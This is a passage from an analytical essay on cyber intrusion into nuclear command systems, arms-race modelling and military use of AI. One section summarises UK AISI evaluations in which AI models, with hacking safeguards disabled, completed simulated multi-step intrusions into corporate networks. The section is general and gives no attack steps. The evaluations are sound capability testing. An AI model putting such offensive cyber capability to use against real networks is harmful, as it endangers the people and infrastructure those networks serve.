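A state can lose its secret access to a network once the victim learns of it, because the victim can disconnect the equipment, repair the flaw or change the procedure. A missile, by contrast, still works after rivals have watched a test, and they fear it more.

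One Cold War example is Canopy Wing, an American programme to find ways of disrupting Soviet military communications. In the 1980s James Hall, an American soldier spying for East Germany, handed over documents about it. Once Moscow knew what the Americans were looking for, it could look for the same weaknesses and remove them. Any American threat based on the programme would have given Moscow the same opportunity.

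If a government threatens a rival without giving details, the rival has little reason to believe it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the government has access to its nuclear network. If a government without access would be just as likely to make the same threat, then by Bayes' theorem the rival's estimate should stay at 10 per cent after the threat. To change the rival's mind, the government would have to reveal something that only an intruder could know, and that would help the rival find the intrusion.

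In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued that cyber operations against nuclear command are dangerous because they are secret. Deterrence works when each side knows roughly what the other can do. If one side has secretly disabled part of the other's force, the victim may stand firm in a crisis because it believes its weapons work, while the intruder pushes harder because it believes they don't. Researchers have also found signs of this overconfidence in war games.

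Exposure usually destroys an intruder's access, but there are exceptions. Sutton testified that the Chinese groups had persisted even after discovery, partly because the infrastructure they entered is so large and shared by so many companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as a warning. China could hint at that access because the United States already knew about it. A nuclear command network is much smaller than a country's utilities, and its owner has every reason to clean it thoroughly, so an intruder discovered there would probably lose more of its access.

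A state can also build a general reputation for cyber capability. The American admissions about Iran and Venezuela showed other governments that Cyber Command is capable, without identifying any access it still has. Such a reputation may make an opponent more cautious, but it can't show that a particular missile would fail to launch.

### Why it is hard to count

Secret access is also hard to include in a comparison of forces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 300 warheads and a rival believes its secret access gives it a one-in-five chance of disabling 80 per cent of them. On average, 252 warheads would still work, but the attack would either fail and leave all 300 or succeed and leave 60.

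Ordinary missile failures are easier to plan for because they are mostly independent. If each of 300 warheads had its own 16 per cent chance of failing, the average would again be 252, and the number that worked would nearly always be between about 239 and 265. The rival could plan around that range, but not around an average of 252 that combines two very different outcomes.

Routine updates and equipment changes can also end an intruder's access without the intruder knowing. If access has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each month, it has a 54 per cent chance of surviving a year and a 29 per cent chance of surviving two. Checking for access would risk exposure, and a successful check doesn't prove that the attack would work, since nobody can rehearse it on the real system.

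Even the government whose nuclear systems are targeted cannot count the cyber intrusions into them. It may assume that no intruder is present or, after finding one, that there must be others. Two governments with identical missile forces could therefore disagree widely about the balance between them, and satellite photographs would not settle the question.

### Schneider's objection

Much of the literature concludes from these uncertainties that cyber operations make nuclear war more likely. *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, treats disruption of command and control as one of three ways new technologies affect stability. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, objects that far too much of this work rests on unfounded hypotheses about how capable cyber weapons are and how leaders would respond to them. She finds that writers start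 from the same facts and reach opposite conclusions.

Researchers disagree about the effects of entanglement, the use of the same satellites, links or command posts for nuclear and conventional operations. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, argues that in a conventional war between the United States and Russia or China, each side would have strong reasons to attack these shared systems and might cripple the other's nuclear command by accident. Jon Lindsay and Joseph Nye argue that governments have a reason to hold back when military and civilian systems depend on each other, because the damage could spread to things they value.

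Writers also disagree about the effects of uncertainty. Some think a government unsure whether its command system is secure will be tempted to fire first while it still can, especially if its arsenal is small. Others think an attacker unsure whether its cyber operation will work has good reason to hold back.

Schneider sorts most of these writers into two camps. One reasons from theories of nuclear deterrence and is mostly pessimistic. The other studies large datasets of past cyber incidents, cyber operations in wars, war games and surveys, and finds little evidence that hacking makes crises more violent. The second camp has better data, but none of the real incidents was a known attack on a major power's nuclear command, so using them to predict the effects of such an attack also relies on an assumption.

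She proposes that the structure of the network explains some of the disagreement. A network with a few large hubs and few routes between them is efficient and easy to control, but it can collapse if an attacker disables a hub. A network with many small parts and many routes degrades slowly. She predicts the following main danger in each case:

| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small parts, many routes |
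|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent use: a conventional war damages nuclear systems and leads to escalation nobody planned | Accidental use: the network is so complex that something goes wrong |
| Separate from conventional forces | Deliberate use: an attacker sees a chance to strike first | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

If an order can travel by three independent routes and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of cutting each, the chance of cutting all three is one in 1,000. If all three routes share a component that the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of disabling, the chance of stopping the order rises to about 5 per cent. This is why Schneider worries about parts that many weapons share, although she thinks tampering with them would take years of planning.

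She argues that an attack on a single sensor would matter little because others would fill the gap. An attack on a command post would matter most but would be the hardest to carry out. She considers false data the most dangerous method overall because it is more feasible than disabling a command post and could lead operators to distrust everything on their screens. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers caught the error by checking with the sensor sites, which would not have worked if they had also doubted the sites' reports.

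Schneider's scheme is easier to test than the arguments she criticises, since analysts could in principle map a network and see which category it fits. But she has not tested it, and governments keep the maps secret. Part of the scheme also depends on her argument that varied weapons are safer because an attacker would have to spend time and money developing a separate way into each. AI has been quickly reducing some of the time and money needed.

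### What AI could do by late 2026

Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, put cyber at the top of a list of five threats in his first public speech as commander, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Top of "Threat Vector" List For STRATCOM Commander*. In August 2026 he warned that adversaries could use the most advanced AI to improve their cyber operations and to support targeting in ways that leave leaders less time to decide, as Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reported. He spoke about AI in general and gave no example of an AI system finding a flaw in nuclear software.

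The best public measurements of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version did so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show a clear improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five.

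AISI spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Twelve successes in a row suggest a true success rate of at least about 78 per cent under the same conditions.

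Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions for reaching it, and had not planted a route for them to find. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

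The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and, for technical reasons, disabled one set of the network's defences. The network still had automatic protection, but no people or AI responded to the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. He also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

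### Why a company network is a poor guide to a nuclear one

AISI connected its models to the test network in advance, so its test skipped the intelligence work of gaining access. Many nuclear systems have no link to the internet, and an attacker would first need an insider or a compromised supplier. Isolation can fail, as it did when Stuxnet reached the offline control systems at Natanz. But an advanced AI model runs on large computers in a data centre, and an attacker couldn't easily consult one from inside an isolated network.

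That matters because the Astra models succeeded largely by experiment, forming ideas about how the defences worked, trying them and learning from the results. On a nuclear network, each failed attempt might alert somebody, and an attacker without a connection would have to plan the operation in advance. The code in a Minuteman launch centre also lacks the extensive public documentation that models can learn from when attacking commercial software, although a state that stole a copy of the code could study it at leisure.

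AISI's test also had a different goal, which a model met by gaining administrative control of the research area. An attacker who wanted to prevent nuclear retaliation would have to disrupt several kinds of weapon, starting at a chosen moment and lasting long enough. Nuclear states have designed their systems to prevent this. Besides launch codes and two-person rules, *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes safeguards that limit how much of the force one compromised part can reach.

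Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting into an isolated system, a 10 per cent chance of then gaining control of it, and a 10 per cent chance of turning that control into a lasting effect across the force. The overall chance of success is one in 10,000. If AI made the second step certain, the chance would rise to one in 1,000, and the operation would still almost certainly fail. AI may also help with the other steps, for example by searching a supplier's office network for a way in.

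The comparison is closer for the networks that support the weapons. Contractors, maintenance depots and the offices that manage spare parts use much the same commercial software as ordinary companies. An intruder there could steal designs or learn when equipment is due for replacement without touching a launch system. As the United States continues to digitise its nuclear networks, they may also become more like AISI's.

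### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owners. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, discussed how Mythos Preview found flaws in widely used software that experts had considered secure, including one flaw that was 27 years old. Buchanan advises Anthropic, so he has an interest in the model's reputation, but the flaws are real and other programmers can check them.

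The owner of nuclear software has large advantages over an attacker. He has the source code and can search it for flaws openly, for as long as he likes. An attacker usually has to steal a copy or work without one. When the owner repairs a flaw, he shuts out every intruder who was relying on it, including those he never discovered.

The owner of a program has to find nearly every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program contains 20 serious flaws and the owner has a 90 per cent chance of finding and repairing each. The chance that none remains is only about 12 per cent. At 99 per cent per flaw it is about 82 per cent, so the last improvements in a search tool help the defender far more than the early ones. An attacker using the same tool might miss the same flaws as the defender, but one with a newer tool might find them.

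Repairing flaws also takes longer than finding them. DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, ran a contest for automated systems that find and fix flaws in code, with a final in August 2025. The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. AI has improved considerably since then, so the proportions may be higher now. But a repair to nuclear software must also pass testing and certification, and the errors in Minuteman's guidance code show how much these checks can miss, so a hurried repair could do more harm than the flaw it removes.

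Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old equipment they cannot scan or update. A company can do this at some expense, but a government can't take its missile-warning computers offline while it waits for a repair, and replacing them takes years. Until the repair arrives, a flaw that AI has found is more dangerous than one nobody knows about, because someone else may have found it too.

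Access to the best models also matters. In April 2026 the National Security Agency could use Mythos Preview, but CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The National Security Agency both spies on foreign networks and protects military ones. When it finds a flaw in software that both the United States and a rival use, it can have the flaw repaired, or keep it secret for use against the rival and leave American systems exposed. Russian and Chinese agencies face the same choice.

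AI probably favours the defender in new nuclear software that engineers can search thoroughly before it enters service, such as the ground programs for the next warning satellites. It probably favours the attacker in old systems that are slow to update, though their isolation limits the attacker's gains. These judgements are tentative because all the public measurements come from other kinds of software. IDA, an American research institute that advises the Pentagon, thinks dialogue among nuclear states might reduce the pressure on these systems by discouraging non-kinetic attacks on them.

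Faster repair would also make a state's secret access to a rival's systems less reliable. If the rival's AI-assisted maintenance cut the chance of that access surviving each month from 95 to 80 per cent, the chance of it lasting a year would be only about 7 per cent. The rival might close the intruder's route without knowing it existed, and the intruder's planners might keep relying on it.

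## Whether the great powers are racing

Governments that can't see each other's software have to guess how good it is, and they may build more than they need if they guess too high. Two governments' moves meet the strict test of an arms race only if each government changed the pace or direction of a programme because of what the other had done.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations about the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model of an arms race, which he published in 1919, describes two states whose levels of arms are x and y:

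dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a state's arms level changes. The term ky is the state's reaction to its rival's arms, and a larger k means a stronger reaction. The term ax is the burden of the state's own arms, which slows the buildup more as the level rises. The constant g is grievance, the hostility that would make a state arm even against an unarmed rival, and it is negative if the state is content. The equation for y has the same terms from the rival's side. The levels can stand for spending or numbers of warheads, but also for a quality such as missile accuracy, as Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*.

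If two equal rivals have a = 0.3, k = 0.2 and g = 1, both settle at level 10. At that level, the rival's arms push each state up by 2 a year, grievance adds 1, and the state's own burden pulls it down by 3, so nothing changes. Equal rivals settle at g/(a − k) whenever a is larger than k.

If each state overestimates the other's hidden software by 5, both settle at 20, and each believes the other is at 25. The error of 5 raises the true level by 10 because each state also reacts to the real growth that the other's error caused.

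If k rises to 0.4, the two states have no resting point they can reach. The formula gives −10, and that level would also be unstable. Starting from 10, both would reach about 44 after ten years and 138 after twenty. Unequal rivals settle only if ab is larger than kl, meaning their burdens together outweigh their reactions.

In these terms, the strict test is whether k and l are above zero. Even if neither state reacted to the other, grievance alone would drive both to build up to about 3.3, and an observer would see both budgets rising. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, Richardson thought that much of what people condemn as aggressive intention is defensiveness. A government that sees its rival arming may therefore blame the rival's grievance (a large g) when the rival is reacting to the government's own arms (a large k).

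### What the equations leave out

Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think", but governments sometimes do. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, modelled governments that divide their resources between arms and other uses without knowing how well the weapons would work in a war. They found that a stable level of arms still existed, so uncertainty need not produce a race among governments that choose deliberately.

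The equations also assume that states react at once. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, delayed each state's response to both its rival and its own burden, to allow for intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory construction. They proved that a long enough delay can make a stable resting point unstable even when ab is larger than kl. In the example with k = 0.2, the limit is about 3.1 years. Beyond that, any small gap between the two states would grow into widening swings, with each ahead in turn. They also found that an earlier researcher, Hill, had put the limit three times too high. The 3.1 years comes from invented numbers and can't be compared with a real programme, but the proof does mean that slow procurement isn't necessarily calming.

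The two equations cover only two rivals, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that China's build-up has replaced the old two-power nuclear order with a more volatile three-power one. If three states with the example's numbers all react to one another, their levels never settle, although any two of them alone would settle at 10. If Russia and China react only to the United States, which is closer to the truth while they are partners, the levels settle at 70 for the United States and 50 for each of the others.

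Software further complicates arms races because the first copy is expensive and later copies cost almost nothing. Smith reports a 1999 argument by Brito and Intriligator that when weapons have increasing returns of this kind, rival arsenals can settle at any of several levels. An arms-control agreement might then move both sides from a high level of arms to a low one, where they would stay without much further effort.

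Richardson tested his model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War. These rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases lay almost exactly on the straight line that his equations predict, though there were only four of them. The total grew by less than 5 per cent in each of the first two years, then by 11 and 21 per cent, so the growth would have counted as a race under Wallace's 10 per cent threshold only from 1912.

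Later tests went less well, and Smith concludes that there is limited statistical evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. Each one's spending from 1962 to 1997 seemed to follow the other's, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became openly nuclear-armed. This is a reason to doubt that the model would work for the United States, Russia and China.

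### Other reasons to build

Growth on both sides does not prove that either is reacting to the other. Smith calls this an identification problem, because the same growth can come from pressures inside each country or from both countries responding to a third. For example, SIPRI estimates that total military spending rose in 2024, after inflation, by 5.7 per cent in the United States, 7 per cent in China and 38 per cent in Russia. Only Russia exceeded Wallace's threshold, and it did so because of the war in Ukraine.

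Much American nuclear spending goes to replacing ageing equipment, so rising costs can be a poor sign of a race. By 2024 the estimated cost of Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman III, had risen by 81 per cent to about $141 billion. The increase came mostly from silos and launch centres that needed far more work than planned, and not from any Russian or Chinese move.

Another explanation looks at the people who build the weapons. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how American missiles changed from moderately accurate weapons for use against cities into highly accurate counterforce ones. He argues that the change depended on engineers, laboratories and armed services wanting accuracy, winning money for it and persuading others that it mattered, and was not a natural or inevitable result of better technology. In his account, they worried less from day to day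 about the Russians than about the next contract, their budget and keeping other organisations out of their area of work.

MacKenzie's argument weakens the simple story that Soviet moves prompted American ones. The Soviet threat still mattered, because it made the budget requests persuasive, and the accuracy that these mundane processes produced then changed what each superpower feared. An outsider applying the strict test to a missile programme therefore needs to know why the government approved it when it did, which is easier to document than why engineers wanted it.

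Governments may also arm against weapons that a rival could build but has not. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles and the United States had no evidence that it planned to build many. But it was able to, so Washington built a large force of Minuteman and Polaris missiles as insurance. McNamara added that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one, and that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

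The speech is unusually good evidence for a race, because a serving defence secretary had little to gain by admitting that his country had overbuilt. It also matches the example in which each side overestimates the other by 5. American satellites soon reduced such overestimates for missiles, but not for software.

### Accuracy and the missiles it threatens

Schlesinger's 1974 decision to improve Minuteman's guidance was partly a response to the Soviet Union, since he cited the Soviet build-up as well as his wish for the option of limited strikes. The initial $77 million for guidance, warhead and re-entry research was about a tenth of 1 per cent of the American defence budget, so a test for an arms race based on total spending would not have detected it.

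American accuracy may have strengthened the case for mobile missiles in Moscow, but it can't have been the original reason for them. Soviet engineers first flew the Temp-2S, a mobile missile, in 1972, two years before Schlesinger's announcement. The Soviet leadership approved a later one, the road-mobile intercontinental Topol, in 1977, and it entered service in 1985. The political scientist Paul Bracken writes in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) that nearly every nuclear state except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles because precise weapons can destroy fixed ones.

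Bracken's account also makes it harder to attribute the Soviet response to accuracy alone. He writes that in the 1980s the United States combined multiple warheads, better accuracy, missile defence and submarine hunting into a theoretical first-strike capability, which produced paranoia and dangerous operating practices in Moscow. The Soviet responses don't show which of the four worried planners most. The Cold War exchange therefore passes the test only in part, because there is a dated American decision with a stated reason but only plausible timing on the Soviet side.

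A more recent case is the fuze on the W76-1, a refurbished warhead that the US Navy received from about 2008 to 2019. Over those years Russia replaced Soviet-era missiles nearing the end of their service lives, and from February 2018 the New START treaty limited both countries to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. There has been no legal limit since the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia did not visibly speed up or enlarge its force in response to the fuze, so this case does not meet the test for a race, judging by what outsiders can count. Any changes Russia made to its guidance code over those years are not public.

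China's nuclear build-up has sped up. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at about 600 warheads in 2025, which implies growth of roughly 25 per cent a year. Independent analysts had counted over 300 in 2020, which would put growth at about 13 per cent a year. According to the Arms Control Association, China's new missile fields and some silos at older ones add 350 launchers. The Pentagon believes that about 100 of the silos now hold missiles.

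Fixed silos seem an odd response to accurate warheads, which can destroy them easily, but they could still serve two purposes. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each of the 350 launchers would use up 700, nearly half of the deployed warheads New START allowed the United States. Silo-based missiles can also be fired quickly, which suits the early-warning counterstrike that Chinese officers describe. Either purpose would make silos a reasonable response to American accuracy, but they would be just as reasonable if China's main concern were a war over Taiwan, missile defence or prestige.

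Beijing's statements don't settle whether China is racing. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control declares that China "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", which denies a motive but doesn't address the silos. Logan and Saunders (2023), in *Discerning the Drivers of China’s Nuclear Force Development*, describe a growing gap between Beijing's restrained language and the forces China is building. In *China’s Expanding Nuclear Capabilities*, a CSIS podcast episode, they discuss six possible explanations and point out that Beijing had given no official reason for the expansion.

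Other analysts suggest motives unrelated to American accuracy or defences. One, quoted by The Cipher Brief, pointed to China's nuclear-armed neighbours (Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea). Another thought that China had long avoided the cost of a large arsenal and could now afford one. China's announced defence budget grew by about 7 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, below Wallace's threshold, but it doesn't list nuclear forces separately and most outsiders think it omits a lot of spending.

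The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* concludes that the visible changes in China's forces don't reveal what arsenal it wants or why, which seems right. On current evidence, nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say whether the build-up is a reaction to the accuracy of American weapons.

### Missile defence and the answers to it

The public record is clearest on missile defence, because each government has cited the other's programme as a reason for its own. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences to a token size.

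| Date | Move | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | The United States announces that it will leave the ABM Treaty | Missile attack by terrorists or rogue states |
| March 2018 | Putin presents Avangard, a hypersonic glider, and other new weapons | The American withdrawal and the defences that followed |
| January 2025 | Trump orders a shield against every kind of missile attack | New delivery systems in the hands of "peer and near-peer adversaries" |
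| May 2025 | Russia and China jointly condemn the planned shield | It is destabilising and ignores the link between offence and defence |

The American move of 2001 was an acceleration, since the missile-defence budget rose from about $5 billion in fiscal year 2001 to almost $8 billion in 2002. But Washington did not claim to be answering Russia, and the few interceptors it built are consistent with the explanation it gave. In the Russian reply of 2018 and the American order of 2025, by contrast, a head of state announced weapons and cited the rival's weapons as the reason.

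The reasons governments give for building weapons may not be their real ones. Putin had an interest in presenting Avangard as a defensive answer, and Soviet engineers had begun work on such a glider in the 1980s, long before the treaty ended. That doesn't much weaken the case that Avangard was a response to missile defence, because the Soviet project began while Reagan was promoting his own missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Trump had called for a missile shield during his election campaign, and American defence companies stood to gain from one whatever Russia did.

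Warning software offers stronger evidence that the powers are reacting to each other. Existing US satellites and radars already track ordinary ballistic missiles, so the United States would hardly need its new low-orbit tracking satellites, or the software that uses them to follow gliders, against those missiles. The new systems respond to a specific weapon, which is the kind of reaction Gray expected to find at the tactical level.

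Each side also has advocates who say that it merely reacts to the other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, published the claim that US initiatives since the 1960s were reactions to opponents' arms programmes and aggressive policies, and did not drive the competition. In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists, which usually takes the opposite view of American weapons, asked whether Reagan's shield was a belated attempt to recover the lead that the United States lost when the Soviet Union reached parity. The National Institute meant its claim to rebut the idea of an arms race. But if Washington has been reacting to Moscow, and Moscow has been reacting to Washington, as Putin says, then the strict test is met.

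Missile defence therefore meets the test for an arms race between the United States and Russia. The exchange has been slow, though, with more than sixteen years between the first two moves in the table, and Russia publishes no spending on Avangard. American spending is easier to see. The $17.5 billion requested for Golden Dome for 2027 is more than three times the whole 2001 missile-defence budget, without adjusting for inflation.

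China's part is less certain. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of adding to its nuclear, space, cyber and missile-defence capabilities and of undermining strategic stability, and in 2025 it joined Russia's protest. Neither document links a particular Chinese weapon to an American defence. Saunders and Logan, in *The Implications of the PLA’s Nuclear Expansion and Modernization*, suggest that if Washington accepted that China could always retaliate, the incentives for a nuclear arms race might weaken, though this could also shake American allies' confidence. Their suggestion assumes that China is reacting at least partly to the United States, and nobody has tested it.

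### AI in military command

Writers who say that militaries are racing to adopt AI often cite a burst of activity in 2017. In April the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. In July China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A national plan takes longer than three months to write, so China's could not have been a response to Project Maven. More likely, all three governments were responding to the rapid, public progress of commercial machine learning over the preceding five years.

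Later documents do refer to rivals. The Pentagon's February 2019 AI strategy cited Chinese and Russian military investment. China's white paper that July said the United States was pursuing innovation in search of absolute military superiority, and it warned of a growing technological gap. These documents are official evidence that the governments watch each other's military AI closely, but, as Gray argued about the Cold War, such attention does not amount to a race.

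Defence spending is not a very useful measure of whether the great powers are racing in AI. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He preferred to call the US–China contest an "adoption competition", in which the winner is whoever makes better use of technology that both can get. At 1 per cent, AI spending could triple in a year and raise the whole budget by only 2 per cent, so a test based on total defence spending would miss the increase. The low figure suggests that AI is still a small part of military spending, but it is weaker evidence that nobody is racing.

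The public evidence on nuclear command is even thinner. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in September 2026 that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries "are racing to integrate AI tools" into conventional systems and nuclear command. His evidence is the Pentagon's phrase "decision advantage", which describes what the US military hopes to gain by processing information faster. He gives no programmes, dates or budgets, and cites no Russian or Chinese sources. He was mainly calling for human control over nuclear decisions, and that argument doesn't depend on there being a race, because a single state could adopt AI recklessly without competing with anyone.

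Bracken's *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) gives a fuller account of how a race would work. In competition over technology, he argues, no advantage lasts long, because "each performance improvement leads to a counter that tries to offset it". As an example, he describes American car insurers that offer a discount to drivers who install a phone app that records their speed, routes and even left turns. The insurer can then work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken calls this highly suggestive of what the American and Chinese militaries are now doing to track moving targets.

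The analogy supports his claim that combined data can be used to track something that moves. But the insured driver has agreed to carry the tracker, whereas a missile crew tries to hide, and the story doesn't include the countermeasure that Bracken says always follows. A military example would need to show, for example, that an improvement in Chinese tracking led the United States to change its submarine operations.

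Bracken's 2020 report comes closer to providing evidence of motive. He says states hunt for mobile missiles because they want to destroy dangerous weapons and because they don't want to fall behind a rival in digital technology, and that the second reason drives the arms race. But he also describes the United States hunting missiles in North Korea and Iran, China tracking ships and aircraft, and Russia seeking to disrupt NATO's movements in eastern Europe. With such different aims, each state may be speeding up for its own reasons. He adds that the plans are highly secret, so readers cannot check them.

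Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, go further and describe a "Tripolar Arms Race", but their evidence is seriously flawed. They cite a SIPRI analysis as evidence that China uses AI to manage warships and assess threat patterns, and later cite the same analysis for almost identical work by India, which suggests they have mixed up the two countries. For Russia, they list hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, which are not AI programmes.

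American leaders talk about AI in general as a race. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, cites the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a November 2025 executive order that compares the task to the Manhattan Project. Neither is about nuclear command, but such language may affect it. Trinkunas and Lin warn that states field new weapons partly in response to hype about emerging technology, and a general told that his country must win the AI race may not ask whether his warning system needs AI.

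A state could also adopt AI because it fears for its own forces, rather than to match a rival's AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to integrate AI in dangerous ways. If that is right, Russia or China might automate part of its command system in response to accurate American weapons or missile defence, even if the Pentagon used no AI. Outsiders who looked only for a rival AI programme would then miss the cause.

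No public document shows any of the three great powers changing an AI programme for nuclear command because of a rival's, so there is too little evidence to judge whether they are racing in this area. Shanahan found in 2025 that no nuclear state seemed to intend to put AI directly into its command systems, which is some evidence against a race. But AI work on the warning and analysis around those systems would be the easiest to hide.

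If Bracken is right that the great powers mainly want to avoid falling behind, Richardson's mathematics is less alarming than the word "race" implies. Richardson also tried a version in which each state reacts to the gap between the two levels instead of to the rival's level, and found that the levels always settle. He rejected it as a full description because arms races do happen, though he had no doubt that rivalry had some effect. With the earlier a and g and a reaction of 0.4 to the gap, equal rivals stop at about 3.3. If each overestimates the other by 5, they stop at 10, three times what they would have wanted with accurate information, and each still believes it is behind.

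## How AI could speed the competition

A government that believes it is behind will look for a way to catch up. AI could help by writing and testing military software faster, making satellites and weapons cheaper to develop, and finding a rival's hidden missiles and submarines in sensor data. The evidence is strongest for writing software and weakest for finding submarines, which would do the most damage to deterrence.

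### Writing and testing software

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, up from a few per cent at most before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and a share of code is a poor measure of output. At 80 per cent, the company would be producing five times as much code as before if its engineers wrote as much as ever, but the same amount if they wrote a fifth as much.

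Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output more directly. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180 per cent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more releases. App stores received more new apps, but people did not use new apps any more than before.

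Their explanation is that people still review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage of work in which the two count equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), that gives:

Y = (0.5A⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In a model where finished work depends on the amount of code coming in and the human effort spent on it, multiplying the code by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises finished work by 24 per cent. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

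The study relies mostly on public projects, excludes software that organisations write for their own use, and can measure quality only indirectly. Nearly all military software is written for internal use, so the 30 per cent figure can't be applied to it. The bottleneck is probably worse for military software, because a larger share of the work comes after the coding.

AI could speed up coding much more than it speeds up a whole guidance project, partly because of nuclear certification. Reviewers have to satisfy themselves that the software does what it should and can't contribute to an unauthorised launch, and more code gives them more to check. If a project takes ten years, including two spent writing code, making the writing ten times faster would only cut the total to 8.2 years.

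Flight tests are slower still. The Air Force flew Minuteman's corrected guidance code twice a year. At that rate, it would take more than five years to make the 11 flights needed for a better than 90 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears in one flight out of five. AI can run thousands of simulated flights in that time, but if the simulation uses the wrong gravity map, every result will be wrong.

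Secrecy adds to the delay. Engineers can't paste classified code into a commercial chatbot, so a defence ministry has to run AI on its own protected computers and approve each new version before anyone uses it. By then the commercial version may be a generation ahead. The models were also trained on little code written for old military computers.

AI should still help with checking. An AI reviewer might well have caught the truncation error in Minuteman's guidance program, which survived until the flight tests. The largest early gains will probably come in software that needs no nuclear certification, such as simulations, satellite ground systems and much of missile defence. Public reports on Golden Dome mostly cover AI used inside the system rather than AI that writes its code. *5 Ways Industry Is Collaborating to Develop Golden Dome* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) describes an Army plan to automate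 chores such as checking that the system's timing matches satellite time. It also describes talks with the defence company Anduril about adding AI to fire-control software.

A rival can't see which programs have sped up. If its planners read that AI writes 80 per cent of a laboratory's code and assume that American guidance software is improving at the same pace, they will overestimate its progress. In Richardson's model, such an error can increase both sides' arms by more than the size of the error.

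### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

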